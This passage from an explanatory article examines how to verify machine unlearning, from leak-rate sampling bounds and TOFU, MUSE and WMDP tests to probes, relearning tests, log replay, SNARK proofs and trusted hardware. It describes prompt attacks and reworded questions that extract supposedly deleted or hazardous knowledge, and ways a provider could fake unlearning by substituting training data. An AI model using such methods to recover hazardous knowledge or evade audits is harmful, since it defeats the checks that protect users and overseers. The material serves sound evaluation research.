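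This is an improvement if the goal is to stop those answers from appearing. But on TOFU, RULE's training used the same questions and detector as the test. On MUSE-News, where Reisizadeh and colleagues checked that the training and test questions didn't overlap, RULE's leak@128 was 0.68, lower than BLUR-NPO's 0.79 and NPO's 0.94 but still far from zero. The two benchmarks also differ in their models and scoring, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference in results.

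RULE also suppresses correct answers more than retraining does. A model retrained without the 20 writers gives the right answer at least once in 128 tries for about 62% of the questions, compared with about 4% for the RULE model. The RULE model must therefore be avoiding answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes guess. Someone who noticed that a chatbot never placed Berg in Tromsø, however often they asked, might reasonably suspect that Tromsø was the answer.

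### When a low score means a broken answer

The multiple-choice format of WMDP creates a different problem. A model that picks at random among four options will choose the right one at least once in eight tries 90% of the time, so a leak@k score that rises with k is weak evidence of knowledge. On the biology questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the score rose for a model unlearned with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal states towards a random direction when it processes hazardous text. The score for NPO stayed at 26%, about what a single random guess would get.

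NPO's low score was not a good sign either. Given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. Without any options, it often wrote gibberish, and its leak score was zero, as it would be for any model too damaged to answer. In at least one case, the RMU model picked a wrong option but included part of the right answer in its explanation.

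*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) finds that some unlearned models score low on WMDP because their answers are badly formatted. The marking program can't mark a reply without a letter from A to D, so a score near 25% may only mean that the model no longer answers with a letter.

An auditor who can see probabilities can get around this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on a research blog of the AI company Anthropic, reports tests of unlearned models on the cybersecurity questions and concludes that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some models scored close to 25% when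 they had to choose a letter. But 14 of the 23 models still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of those questions may be easy to answer by elimination, but the gap between the two ways of asking is hard to explain if the knowledge was gone.

### Changing the question

So far the wording of each question has stayed the same. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examines what happens when it changes. Microsoft Research announced the study on 30 November 2026 under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The researchers trained a model with three billion parameters on all 200 TOFU writers, then used several methods to unlearn two of them, who account for 40 questions.

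For the four methods that change the weights, a second language model rewrote each question in eight styles. Some styles stayed close to the plain question, while others tried to get the model to depart from its usual behaviour. If an attempt failed, the second model revised the question and tried again. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the deleted answer it revealed, and Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as a recovery. This produced 1,280 scored answers.

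| Method | Forget Quality | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget Quality, TOFU's main score, compares the probabilities that the unlearned model gives to right and wrong answers with those from a model retrained without the deleted writers. SimNPO, a method related to NPO, scored almost the maximum of 1, yet the model it produced revealed deleted answers about three quarters of the time.

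A Forget Quality score of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks. The score is the p-value of a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the two models behave alike, so a high value means that the test found no difference. With only 40 questions, it could easily miss one. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also scored above 0.94 with 400 questions, which is better evidence, but Gupta and colleagues tested the changed questions only for the smaller set.

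The recovery rates may also be unreliable. A person who checked ten of the answers agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the scoring model had counted as recoveries. In one, the unlearned model invented occupations for a writer's parents and scored 0.739. In the third disagreement, the model gave the deleted fact but scored 0.190, just under the threshold.

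Gupta and colleagues also report that the scores have a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. This is weak support, because two measures that both give higher scores to familiar phrasing can correlate closely even when both give high scores to false answers. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model named the wrong genre for a writer and still got a ROUGE-L score of 0.8 because the rest of the sentence matched.

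The bigger gap is that the study has no retrained model. Gupta and colleagues compare the recovery rates with those of the model before unlearning, which shows that unlearning made little difference to them. But they don't show how often a model that had never seen the two writers would be counted as leaking. In their main example, the SimNPO model correctly gave a writer's birthplace as Kuwait City. The writer's surname is Al-Kuwaiti, so a model that had never read the biography might well have given the same answer. Guessing seems unlikely to explain most of the 73% to 84%, since many of the deleted answers are long and specific and some came back word for word. But the share due to retained knowledge is probably lower than those figures.

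Rewording the questions may have mattered less than the study's framing suggests. The style closest to a plain question had recovery rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, higher than several more elaborate styles. Multiple-choice versions had the lowest rates, at 45% to 70%. Much of the contrast with Forget Quality may therefore come from reading the model's answers instead of comparing probabilities.

Translating the plain questions into seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 answers (2.95%). The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This test used ROUGE-L to detect leaks, with a threshold that nobody had checked against human judgement. If ROUGE-L compared the answers with English text, a correct answer in Arabic would share almost no words with that text and could not count as a leak. The low rate may therefore reflect the detector more than the languages.

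### What a bound covers

Combining these tools cannot give a guarantee for every possible question, because any useful chatbot will repeat the sentence "Anna Berg was born in Tromsø" if asked to. The auditor has to decide which questions the guarantee should cover, and whether the bound should hold for each of them or on average.

An average over prompts is much easier to guarantee than a result for every prompt. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* gives an average guarantee for a method that keeps revising an answer until a checker accepts it. According to the paper, finding an acceptable answer for every prompt might take an infeasible number of attempts. But an average can hide the worst cases, as it does in membership tests. At an average leak rate of 1%, one question in a hundred might always make the model leak the information, and people can share that question.

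An auditor can't rely on a fixed list of difficult questions either. Gupta and colleagues compared leak scores for the same question in the same style across the four unlearning methods. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.29, so whether a question defeats one method is a poor predictor of whether it will defeat another.

The detector adds its own errors. A keyword search for "Tromsø" would miss "Tromso", as well as an answer that placed Berg in the largest city in northern Norway. If a detector catches only half of all leaks, 1,024 answers with no detected leak put the true leak rate below 0.9%, not 0.45%. False alarms raise the bound too. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor would expect about ten alarms from a model that never leaks, and the bound would be about 2%.

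For models that generate images, *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a bound that covers a whole region of prompts related to a concept, such as violence. The bound adds the detector's estimated errors to the measured leak rate. At 99% confidence, this takes about 12,270 samples to estimate the detector's errors and the same number to estimate the leaks. For a model with no unlearning, the bound on generating violence was 73.7%. The bound still depends on identifying the right region, because a prompt outside it could produce the same images.

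More samples tighten a bound only for the conditions tested. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 80,000 TOFU answers in about ten minutes. At that speed, generating the three million answers needed for a one-in-a-million bound would take a little over six hours. Berg, typing one question every ten seconds, would need nearly a year, and the provider would probably replace the model in that time.

Suppose an auditor runs this test for her and gets 1,024 clean answers to "Where was Anna Berg born?", with top-p at 0.9 and a keyword search for "Tromsø". The bound of 0.45% applies only to that question, setting and keyword. If "Tromsø" has a probability of 3% but more common guesses take up the first 90%, it can never appear at this setting, but it would appear in 3% of answers with top-p at 1. The bound doesn't cover the same question in German, or an answer that names the hospital where Berg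 was born, and it doesn't show whether a little further training would bring the birthplace back.

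## Does looking inside the model settle the matter?

An auditor who has the weights, rather than just a chat window, can read the model's internal states while it processes a question, or train it a little further to see whether a deleted fact comes back. Either test can come close to proving that the model still holds the fact. If a model produces a fact that it couldn't have guessed and that nobody has taught it again, the fact was still in the weights. Proving that the fact is gone is much harder, because the auditor would have to exclude every form in which the weights might store it.

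### Reading a fact from the activations

Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts a fact from those numbers. An auditor could probe for Anna Berg's birthplace like this:

1. Choose a few thousand Norwegians whose birthplaces the model gives correctly.
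2. Run a sentence about each person through the model and save the activations from one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict from the activations whether the person comes from the north or the south of the country.
4. Run the same sentence about Berg and about other people whose data the provider deleted, and count how often the probe is right.

The auditor should repeat this on a model that never saw the deleted data, because a probe can also pick up clues such as a regional surname. If the probe is right 90% of the time on the unlearned model and 60% on the comparison model, the unlearned model has kept some of the deleted information. The result for Berg alone means little, since a coin toss would place her in the north half the time.

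Internal evidence is useful because a model can give a wrong answer while it still contains the right one. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a model that answered simple questions wrongly when the user seemed to have harmful intentions. They restored most of its accuracy with a single internal adjustment.

A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although the right prompts can still extract the information. RMU disrupts the internal states that the probe reads, but the weights that encode the knowledge may be intact.

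A probe also finds only the kind of encoding it was built for. The usual probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model encodes "north" by giving two particular activations the same sign, and "south" by giving them opposite signs. Neither activation alone carries the fact, so the usual probe could miss it, while a probe that multiplied the two activations together would read it perfectly. The auditor also has to pick the right layer and the right sentence. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can rely on different components for the same fact when the question's format changes.

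### How quickly does the knowledge come back?

A relearning test measures how much further training a model needs before it recovers what the provider deleted. A model that still holds the knowledge should recover it quickly, whereas one that has lost it would have to learn it from scratch. But any model will eventually name Tromsø if the auditor trains it on the newspaper's profile of Berg. Deeb and Roger object that such tests usually have no baseline, so nobody can say how many training steps would indicate removal.

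Hsu and colleagues had a baseline because their image classifiers were small enough to retrain. They deleted half the images in one CIFAR-10 class, then trained each unlearned model on the deleted images until its loss on them was within 5% of the original model's.

| Model | Errors on deleted images | Passes needed to relearn them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the images | 9.5% | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0% | 0.2 |
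| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 61.4% | 1.0 |
| SSD | 66.5% | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuning with noise | 10.7% | 20.7 |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | more than 30 |
| RURK | 14.6% | more than 30 |

SSD weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set, SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original only on retained data, and RURK is Hsu and colleagues' own method. The gradient-ascent model got most of the deleted images wrong, far more than the retrained model did, but it relearned them in one pass. Someone looking only at its answers might have concluded that it had forgotten too much.

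Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Models unlearned with SCRUB and RURK took longer than the retrained model, and they can't have forgotten more about the images than a model that never saw them. Something else is probably slowing them down and might also hide leftover knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that some methods deliberately make further training slower or harder.

The measurements are also noisy. Fine-tuning with noise took an average of 20.7 passes to relearn over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6. On a much smaller set of images, RURK relearned in 2 passes and the retrained model in 3.3, so RURK looks resistant to relearning in one experiment but appears to retain a little of the forgotten information in the other.

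### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's own test avoids teaching the model the facts being tested. The auditor takes facts that are unrelated to one another and that the provider has tried to remove, splits them at random into two groups, T and V, then trains the unlearned model on T and questions it about V. Because the facts are unrelated, training on T can't teach the model the answers to V, but it may undo whatever was stopping the model from giving them.

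They define removal in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could settle by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after training, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949 and the training data had reflected that, unlearning would have led to the same distribution of weights. As with exact unlearning, this is a property of the procedure, and nobody can calculate it from a single model. High accuracy on V shows that the mutual information is well above zero. Accuracy near chance only suggests that it is low.

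Deeb and Roger applied three methods to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP. Each test used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. After the unlearned models were trained on T, their accuracy on V was at least 88% of the original model's after the same training.

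That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is still 83% of the original's lead over guessing.

The results differed for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model through fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned these birthdays scored at most 31.2% after training on T. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a rate just under 35% is about what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. TOFU also teaches its facts through fine-tuning, so a method may look better on TOFU than it would at removing something learned in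 the main training run, such as Berg's birthplace.

They also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the information it was supposed to have forgotten. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the unlearning didn't change the layers that had learned them. Training on T raised it to 83%.

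The test could still fail on a model in which each fact is hidden in a different place, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because recovering one fact wouldn't help to recover the next. An average score can also fail to reveal a few remaining facts. A model that had lost 150 of the 157 facts and kept seven, perhaps including Berg's birthplace, would score about 28%, compared with 25% for complete removal, and luck alone typically moves such a score by 3 or 4 points.

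### Models that never read the material

Later work has mostly confirmed the 2024 result. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review attempts to make language models resist tampering and report that several hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo them. Shone and Dunlap's 2026 tests suggested that most unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it.

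O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering out documents related to hazardous biology, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. They then trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

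The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal states when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only Wikipedia articles that contained nothing about the hazardous topics. Training on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores.

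This is strong evidence that the other models had kept the knowledge, since a model that lacks it evidently needs far more training to acquire it. The comparison is imperfect because the filter was deliberately broad and probably removed harmless biology that would have made the hazardous material easier to learn. A model retrained with only the most hazardous documents removed might therefore learn that material faster than the filtered models did.

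A higher score after further training doesn't always mean knowledge has come back. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing would score 25%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Even so, when they trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology, the scores often went up. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. In a relearning test on unlearned models, the same effect could look like recovered knowledge.

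The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone supplied it. When given the abstract of a biology paper, they did well on questions about it. Similarly, a chatbot with a search tool could find the newspaper's profile and tell a stranger where Berg was born, even if its weights contained nothing about her.

### Comparing the model before and after

Instead of looking for a particular fact, a verifier can check whether the model's internal states changed in the way that unlearning should change them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, do this for image classifiers. Their verifier runs each image through the original and the unlearned model and measures four changes:

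- which units in a layer are active, and which are the most active;
- how far the activations as a whole have turned in a new direction;
- how many of the image's ten nearest neighbours, among a set of reference images, have been replaced by others;
- how much support the image has lost from reference images of its own class.

Any further training shifts a network's activations somewhat, so the verifier makes the same measurements on an equal number of retained images and takes the difference between the two averages for each measurement. A permutation test then shows how large these differences could get by chance. The verifier shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" 1,000 times and recalculates the four differences each time. It puts them on a common scale and takes the second largest, so that one odd measurement can't determine the result. If the value with the true labels is higher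 than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the verifier accepts that the model has unlearned the images.

Across six unlearning methods and three image collections, the verifier accepted an average of 98.9% of unlearned models when the request was to delete a whole class or person, and 94.9% when it was to delete a tenth of the images from every class. In one set of tests, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images when the verifier had no retained images for comparison. The verifier also rejected more than 99% of attempts to fake unlearning by changing only the outputs.

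These are good rates, but each verdict is still the result of a calibrated test. For requests covering individual images, the verifier rejected 4% of the models that Zhou and colleagues had fully retrained without them, which is exact unlearning by definition. It also accepted many models when the provider had done only part of the work:

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual images |
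|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 99.6% | 96.1% |

If half of providers finished a request to forget individual images and half stopped three quarters of the way through, about 40% of the models that passed would come from providers who stopped. In another check, Zhou and colleagues trained models for ten extra passes on the images they were supposed to forget. The verifier wrongly accepted 3.2% of these models when the request covered whole classes and 7.1% when it covered individual images.

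Another problem is that Zhou and colleagues score an acceptance as correct if the unlearning method ran on the full request, whether or not it removed everything. One of their six methods is SSD, whose models relearned deleted images in 7 passes instead of 17 in Hsu and colleagues' experiment. An acceptance therefore shows that the update affected the requested images in particular, but not that the information is gone.

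This approach would be hard to apply to Berg. If her three documents are compared with three retained ones, there are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six are labelled as hers, so even the clearest possible difference would come up by chance one time in 20. The verifier also needs the original model and has to trust the software that reports the activations. Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left generative models to future work.

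### Places where nobody has looked

Traces can also survive just outside the examples that a test covers, as in Hsu and colleagues' altered copies of forgotten images. The researchers call this residual knowledge, and they measure it around each deleted image as

Pr[unlearned model recognises an altered copy] / Pr[retrained model recognises an altered copy].

Hsu and colleagues estimate the two probabilities from 100 copies with a little random noise. If the unlearned model recognises 60 of the copies and the retrained model 40, the ratio is 1.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio about as high as it was before unlearning. RURK trains the model to get altered copies wrong. It kept the ratio close to 1 for the smallest alterations and pushed it lower for larger ones. This helps against the alterations they tried, but the model could still hold traces of another kind.

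They also prove that some disagreement between unlearned and retrained models is "inevitable", even with an (ε, δ) certificate. They treat each image as a point on the surface of a sphere with as many dimensions as the image has numbers. For CIFAR-10, that is 3,072 dimensions. If a sphere with that many dimensions has a radius of 1, over 98% of its surface lies within 0.05 of any region that covers half of it. So if the two models disagree on half of all possible images, nearly every image is close to one they disagree on.

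The theorem is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests, so the case for a practical risk rests on the measurements. The theorem assumes that the models agree on no more than half of all possible images. The minimum probability of disagreement it guarantees is no higher than the share of models that may exceed a certificate's limit, about 3 in 100,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

For a language model, the space to search is far larger. The weights are a fixed file, so there is a definite answer to whether any 20-token prompt would make the model name Tromsø as Berg's birthplace. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 such prompts, and some of them already contain the answer. Even checking them all would not show what a little further training could bring back.

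An auditor could avoid this search with a complete account of how the network's weights produce its answers. Nobody has one for a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards one for years by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

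Partial tools keep improving, which affects how much weight a negative result deserves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, it detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. An auditor who found no trace of Tromsø with an earlier version might find one in the same weights with the new version.

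A search that finds nothing is still evidence of forgetting if the auditor knows how often the search misses. Suppose it finds 90% of hidden facts and never raises a false alarm, and the auditor starts from even odds that Berg's birthplace is still in the model. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the birthplace is still there falls to about 9%. But the 90% is hard to establish, because researchers can measure it only on models where they know a fact is hidden, usually because they hid it themselves, as Deeb and Roger did with the invented birthdays. The figure may be much lower for a fact that became hidden in some other way.

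## Can it be proved that the deletion procedure was carried out?

A search of the weights can always miss something, so a verifier might do better to ask whether the provider carried out the deletion procedure, which has a yes or no answer. Tests of a model's outputs can't show this, because a provider that has unlearned nothing can still pass them, as Xue and colleagues warn. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the only claim about unlearning anyone can audit is a claim about the procedure, because a model can end up with the same weights whether or not a particular record was in its training data.

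### The same castle from different blocks

Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle from blocks lent by friends. Each friend's blocks end up all over the castle, so the obvious way to return one friend's blocks is to take the castle apart and start again. But if a second friend lent identical blocks that are still in the box, the builder could hand those over and leave the castle alone. A skilled painter could even repaint the requested blocks to look like someone else's and deny ever having used them.

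In training, averaging does the work of the paint. Each step uses a batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of what the individual examples call for. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² is the total variance of the individual steps, then

Pr[a batch's step is t or more away from the overall average] ≤ σ²/(bt²).

With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, a batch of 10,000 examples has at most a 1% chance of giving a step 0.1 or more away from the mean. Two such batches will therefore give steps within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time, even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, large enough batches make it almost certain that one dataset can stand in for another drawn from the same source.

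If Anna Berg's newspaper profile was in one batch, a batch without it might have produced nearly the same training step. The provider could then claim, more or less correctly, that training without the profile could have produced its existing weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that no property of the weights can show that a model has unlearned. The evidence has to show that the algorithm removes a record's effect and that the provider ran it.

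This is a problem more for the record claim than for the knowledge claim. If training without the profile could have produced exactly these weights, the model reveals the same information whether or not it was trained on the profile. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a training run may leak little about any one record if its data is easy to substitute.

Thudi and colleagues call the definition behind approximate unlearning "incorrect". That criticism seems fair for methods that only measure the distance between two sets of weights, but not for (ε, δ) certificates, which compare distributions of models. They accept that such certificates are rigorous, but someone still has to check that the provider ran the certified algorithm.

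### Replaying the training log

One way to check is to keep a log. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a log with which a company can show that it did the work of training a model. The company saves the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings for each step. The verifier then works through it:

1. Test whether the starting weights look random, so that the log can't begin from a model that has already learned something. Fewer than ten training steps are enough to fail this test.
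2. Load the weights saved before a step, and run that step on the listed data.
3. Compare the result with the next saved weights, and accept the step if the distance is below a threshold.

To show that its model had forgotten Berg, the provider would retrain it and submit a log in which no batch contains her three documents. Thudi and colleagues object that a provider who never retrained already has a genuine log of the original run. It only has to replace Berg's documents, in the few steps that used them, with other data that gives nearly the same result. Jia and colleagues were worried about a different case, in which a thief has only the finished model and would have to fake the whole log.

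Spot checks are weak against this kind of cheating. If each of Berg's three documents appeared in one step out of 100,000, and the verifier replayed a random 1% of the steps, there would be a 97% chance of missing all three. Replaying the steps that changed the weights most, as Jia and colleagues do to save computation, wouldn't help, because the substitution leaves all the saved weights unchanged. A fingerprint of the old model, taken before the request, would help. Retraining from a new random start would practically never produce identical weights, so an exact match would show that the provider hadn't retrained the model.

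Replaying every step takes as much computation as training the model again. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so a log with a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take up 1.6 petabytes.

### Would substitute data pass?

Thudi and colleagues tested data substitution on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the replayed weights differed from the logged ones by about 10⁻⁶. The difference stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the substitutes had to come from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data.

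Such a small difference may get past a verifier, depending on how much an honest replay differs. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors (GPUs) choose the order for speed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences on a similar digit-reading network, using two kinds of GPU.

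| What the verifier replays | Difference from the logged weights |
|---|---|
| Honest log, same kind of GPU | 10⁻⁸ |
| Honest log, other kind of GPU | 10⁻⁷ |
| Honest log, same kind of GPU, deterministic settings | 0 |
| Honest log, other kind of GPU, deterministic settings | 10⁻⁶ |
| Substituted data, batches of 1,000 (Thudi and colleagues) | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Substituted data from a pool of 1,000 images (Thudi and colleagues) | below 10⁻⁴ |

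A verifier with the right GPU would catch both substitutions easily. One with the wrong GPU and deterministic settings would have to allow differences of 10⁻⁶, and the better substitution might go undetected. Lowering that tolerance to 10⁻⁸ would make the verifier reject honest providers. Log replay therefore has false positives and false negatives, like any other threshold test, even though it is meant to answer a yes-or-no question.

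In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) avoid the threshold by requiring an exact match. They give conditions that a verifier can check efficiently on the saved weights, and prove that when these hold, no other set of samples could have produced that training step. The conditions held at every point they sampled, including points where the earlier method had found the data replaceable. They also find that small errors grow as training continues, until the final models differ noticeably. In a talk on the paper, Baluta proposed that courts could use the test in copyright disputes over training data.

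Suliman and colleagues agree that an exact match is possible with the original hardware, software and random seeds, but consider it unrealistic to demand one when the original hardware isn't available. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, work on removing hardware noise, which would make exact comparison possible more often.

In Suliman and colleagues' experiments, the known kinds of substitution were usually detectable even with an allowance for noise. When they replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest training at two of the three levels of numerical precision, and 100 times at the third. When they replaced one example, the error ranged from about the same size as the noise to nearly 100,000 times larger. Substitutes are harder to find early in training, because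 the model has not yet learned the record and the record changes the weights more. A record comes up once in every pass through the data, so the provider would have to replace it undetected every time.

These results may not carry over to a chatbot. The largest network in the experiments had 5.7 million weights. Substitution came closest to passing with large batches, low-precision arithmetic and few examples to replace. Developers usually train large language models with large batches at low precision, and Berg's three documents would be a tiny part of any batch.

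Suliman and colleagues also ask whether a perfect substitute could exist. For a fully connected network trained on one example at a time, they prove that it can't. For larger batches, infinitely many exist if

db > d₁(d + b),

where d is the number of inputs per example, b the batch size and d₁ the number of units in the first layer. With 32 images of 784 pixels and eight units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so the condition holds. But the substitutes they constructed are not guaranteed to be valid images, because their pixel values can fall outside the permitted range. They conjecture that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible, which nobody has proved. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds that a substitute batch need not be the same size as the original, and proposes defences against two known kinds of substitution.

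These replies make a complete log much better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggested. They don't help a verifier who has only the finished weights, because the tests all need the log. They also can't distinguish exact duplicates, so if two websites carry the same copy of Berg's profile, the provider can list one in place of the other and the replay will still match perfectly.

### A cryptographic proof

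Log replay also requires the verifier to see the training data and repeat the work. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) replaces replay with cryptographic proof, using hash functions and SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. A SNARK is a short proof that a program ran correctly, which others can check without seeing the program's private inputs.

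The provider and the users first agree on the programs for training and unlearning, including any random seed. The protocol then has four parts:

1. **Commit to the data.** The provider gives each record a unique identifier and publishes hashes of the training set, the model and a list of deleted records, which starts out empty. It can't change any of these later without changing the hash.
2. **Prove the training.** A SNARK shows that the agreed program, run on the committed data, produced the committed model, and that no newly added record is on the deleted list.
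3. **Prove the update.** After a deletion request, the provider runs the unlearning program, moves the record to the deleted list and publishes new hashes. A second SNARK shows that it ran the program correctly, that the deleted list has only grown, and that no record is in both the training set and the deleted list.
4. **Prove the absence.** The provider shows the user that their record is on the deleted list. Since the two lists have no records in common, the record can't be in the training set.

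This largely solves the problem of the painted photographs. The new training set must be the old one minus the deleted records, and the agreed program determines the batches, so the provider can't choose convenient substitutes afterwards.

In the formal definition of security, a provider cheats successfully if it proves that it deleted a record and later trains on that record again. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that no attacker with realistic computing power can do this with more than a negligible probability, as long as the hash function and the SNARK are secure. Even this guarantee has an error rate, but it is too small to matter in practice, and the verifier gets a yes or no about whether the procedure was carried out.

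Users also have to check every later update, or the provider could put their record back. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a trusted auditor could do this for everyone.

The cost is high even for tiny models. These times are for 100 records with ten features each and three passes through the data, on a server with two processors:

| Task | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
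| Delete ten records by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Delete ten records by subtracting their stored updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Delete ten records by raising the loss on them | 53 s | 20 s |
| Train a neural network with four hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The proof of absence takes less than a second. Another version of the SNARK cuts the time to check the regression's training to one second. But with this version, proving the training takes about 34 minutes, and each user needs about eight minutes of preparation the first time.

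### From four units to billions of weights

Newer systems handle much larger models by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves the training of an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. With the smaller of two adapters, each step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours if the provider proved them one after another. A laptop can check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. This would help Berg only if the provider had used her documents in fine-tuning. If they were in the main training run, they influenced the fixed weights, whose training the proof doesn't cover.

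*zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles whole language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving one challenge of 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. This is a huge advance on a network with four hidden units, but a challenge covers only a very small part of a training run. At 130.6 seconds for every 512 tokens, proving 500 billion tokens would take about 4,000 years on the same hardware. A provider could instead prove a random sample of the steps, but the verifier would again have only a probabilistic guarantee, and the sample could easily miss the few steps that involved Berg.

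### Trusted hardware

Another option is to run the whole procedure on a computer that its owner can't interfere with. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded into it, and an outsider can trace that signature back to the manufacturer. The provider could load a retraining program that hashes its input files, trains a model and signs the hashes and the model together. The program has to hash the files itself, because a measurement of the software doesn't show what data it later read. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a system by Weng and colleagues that combines this approach with SISA.

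Until recently, most of this hardware protected ordinary processors rather than GPUs. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside such a processor is often impractical. The paper's system keeps the model and the random numbers in a trusted core and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The core then recomputes some of the GPU's results to check them, so again there is only a probability of detecting false ones.

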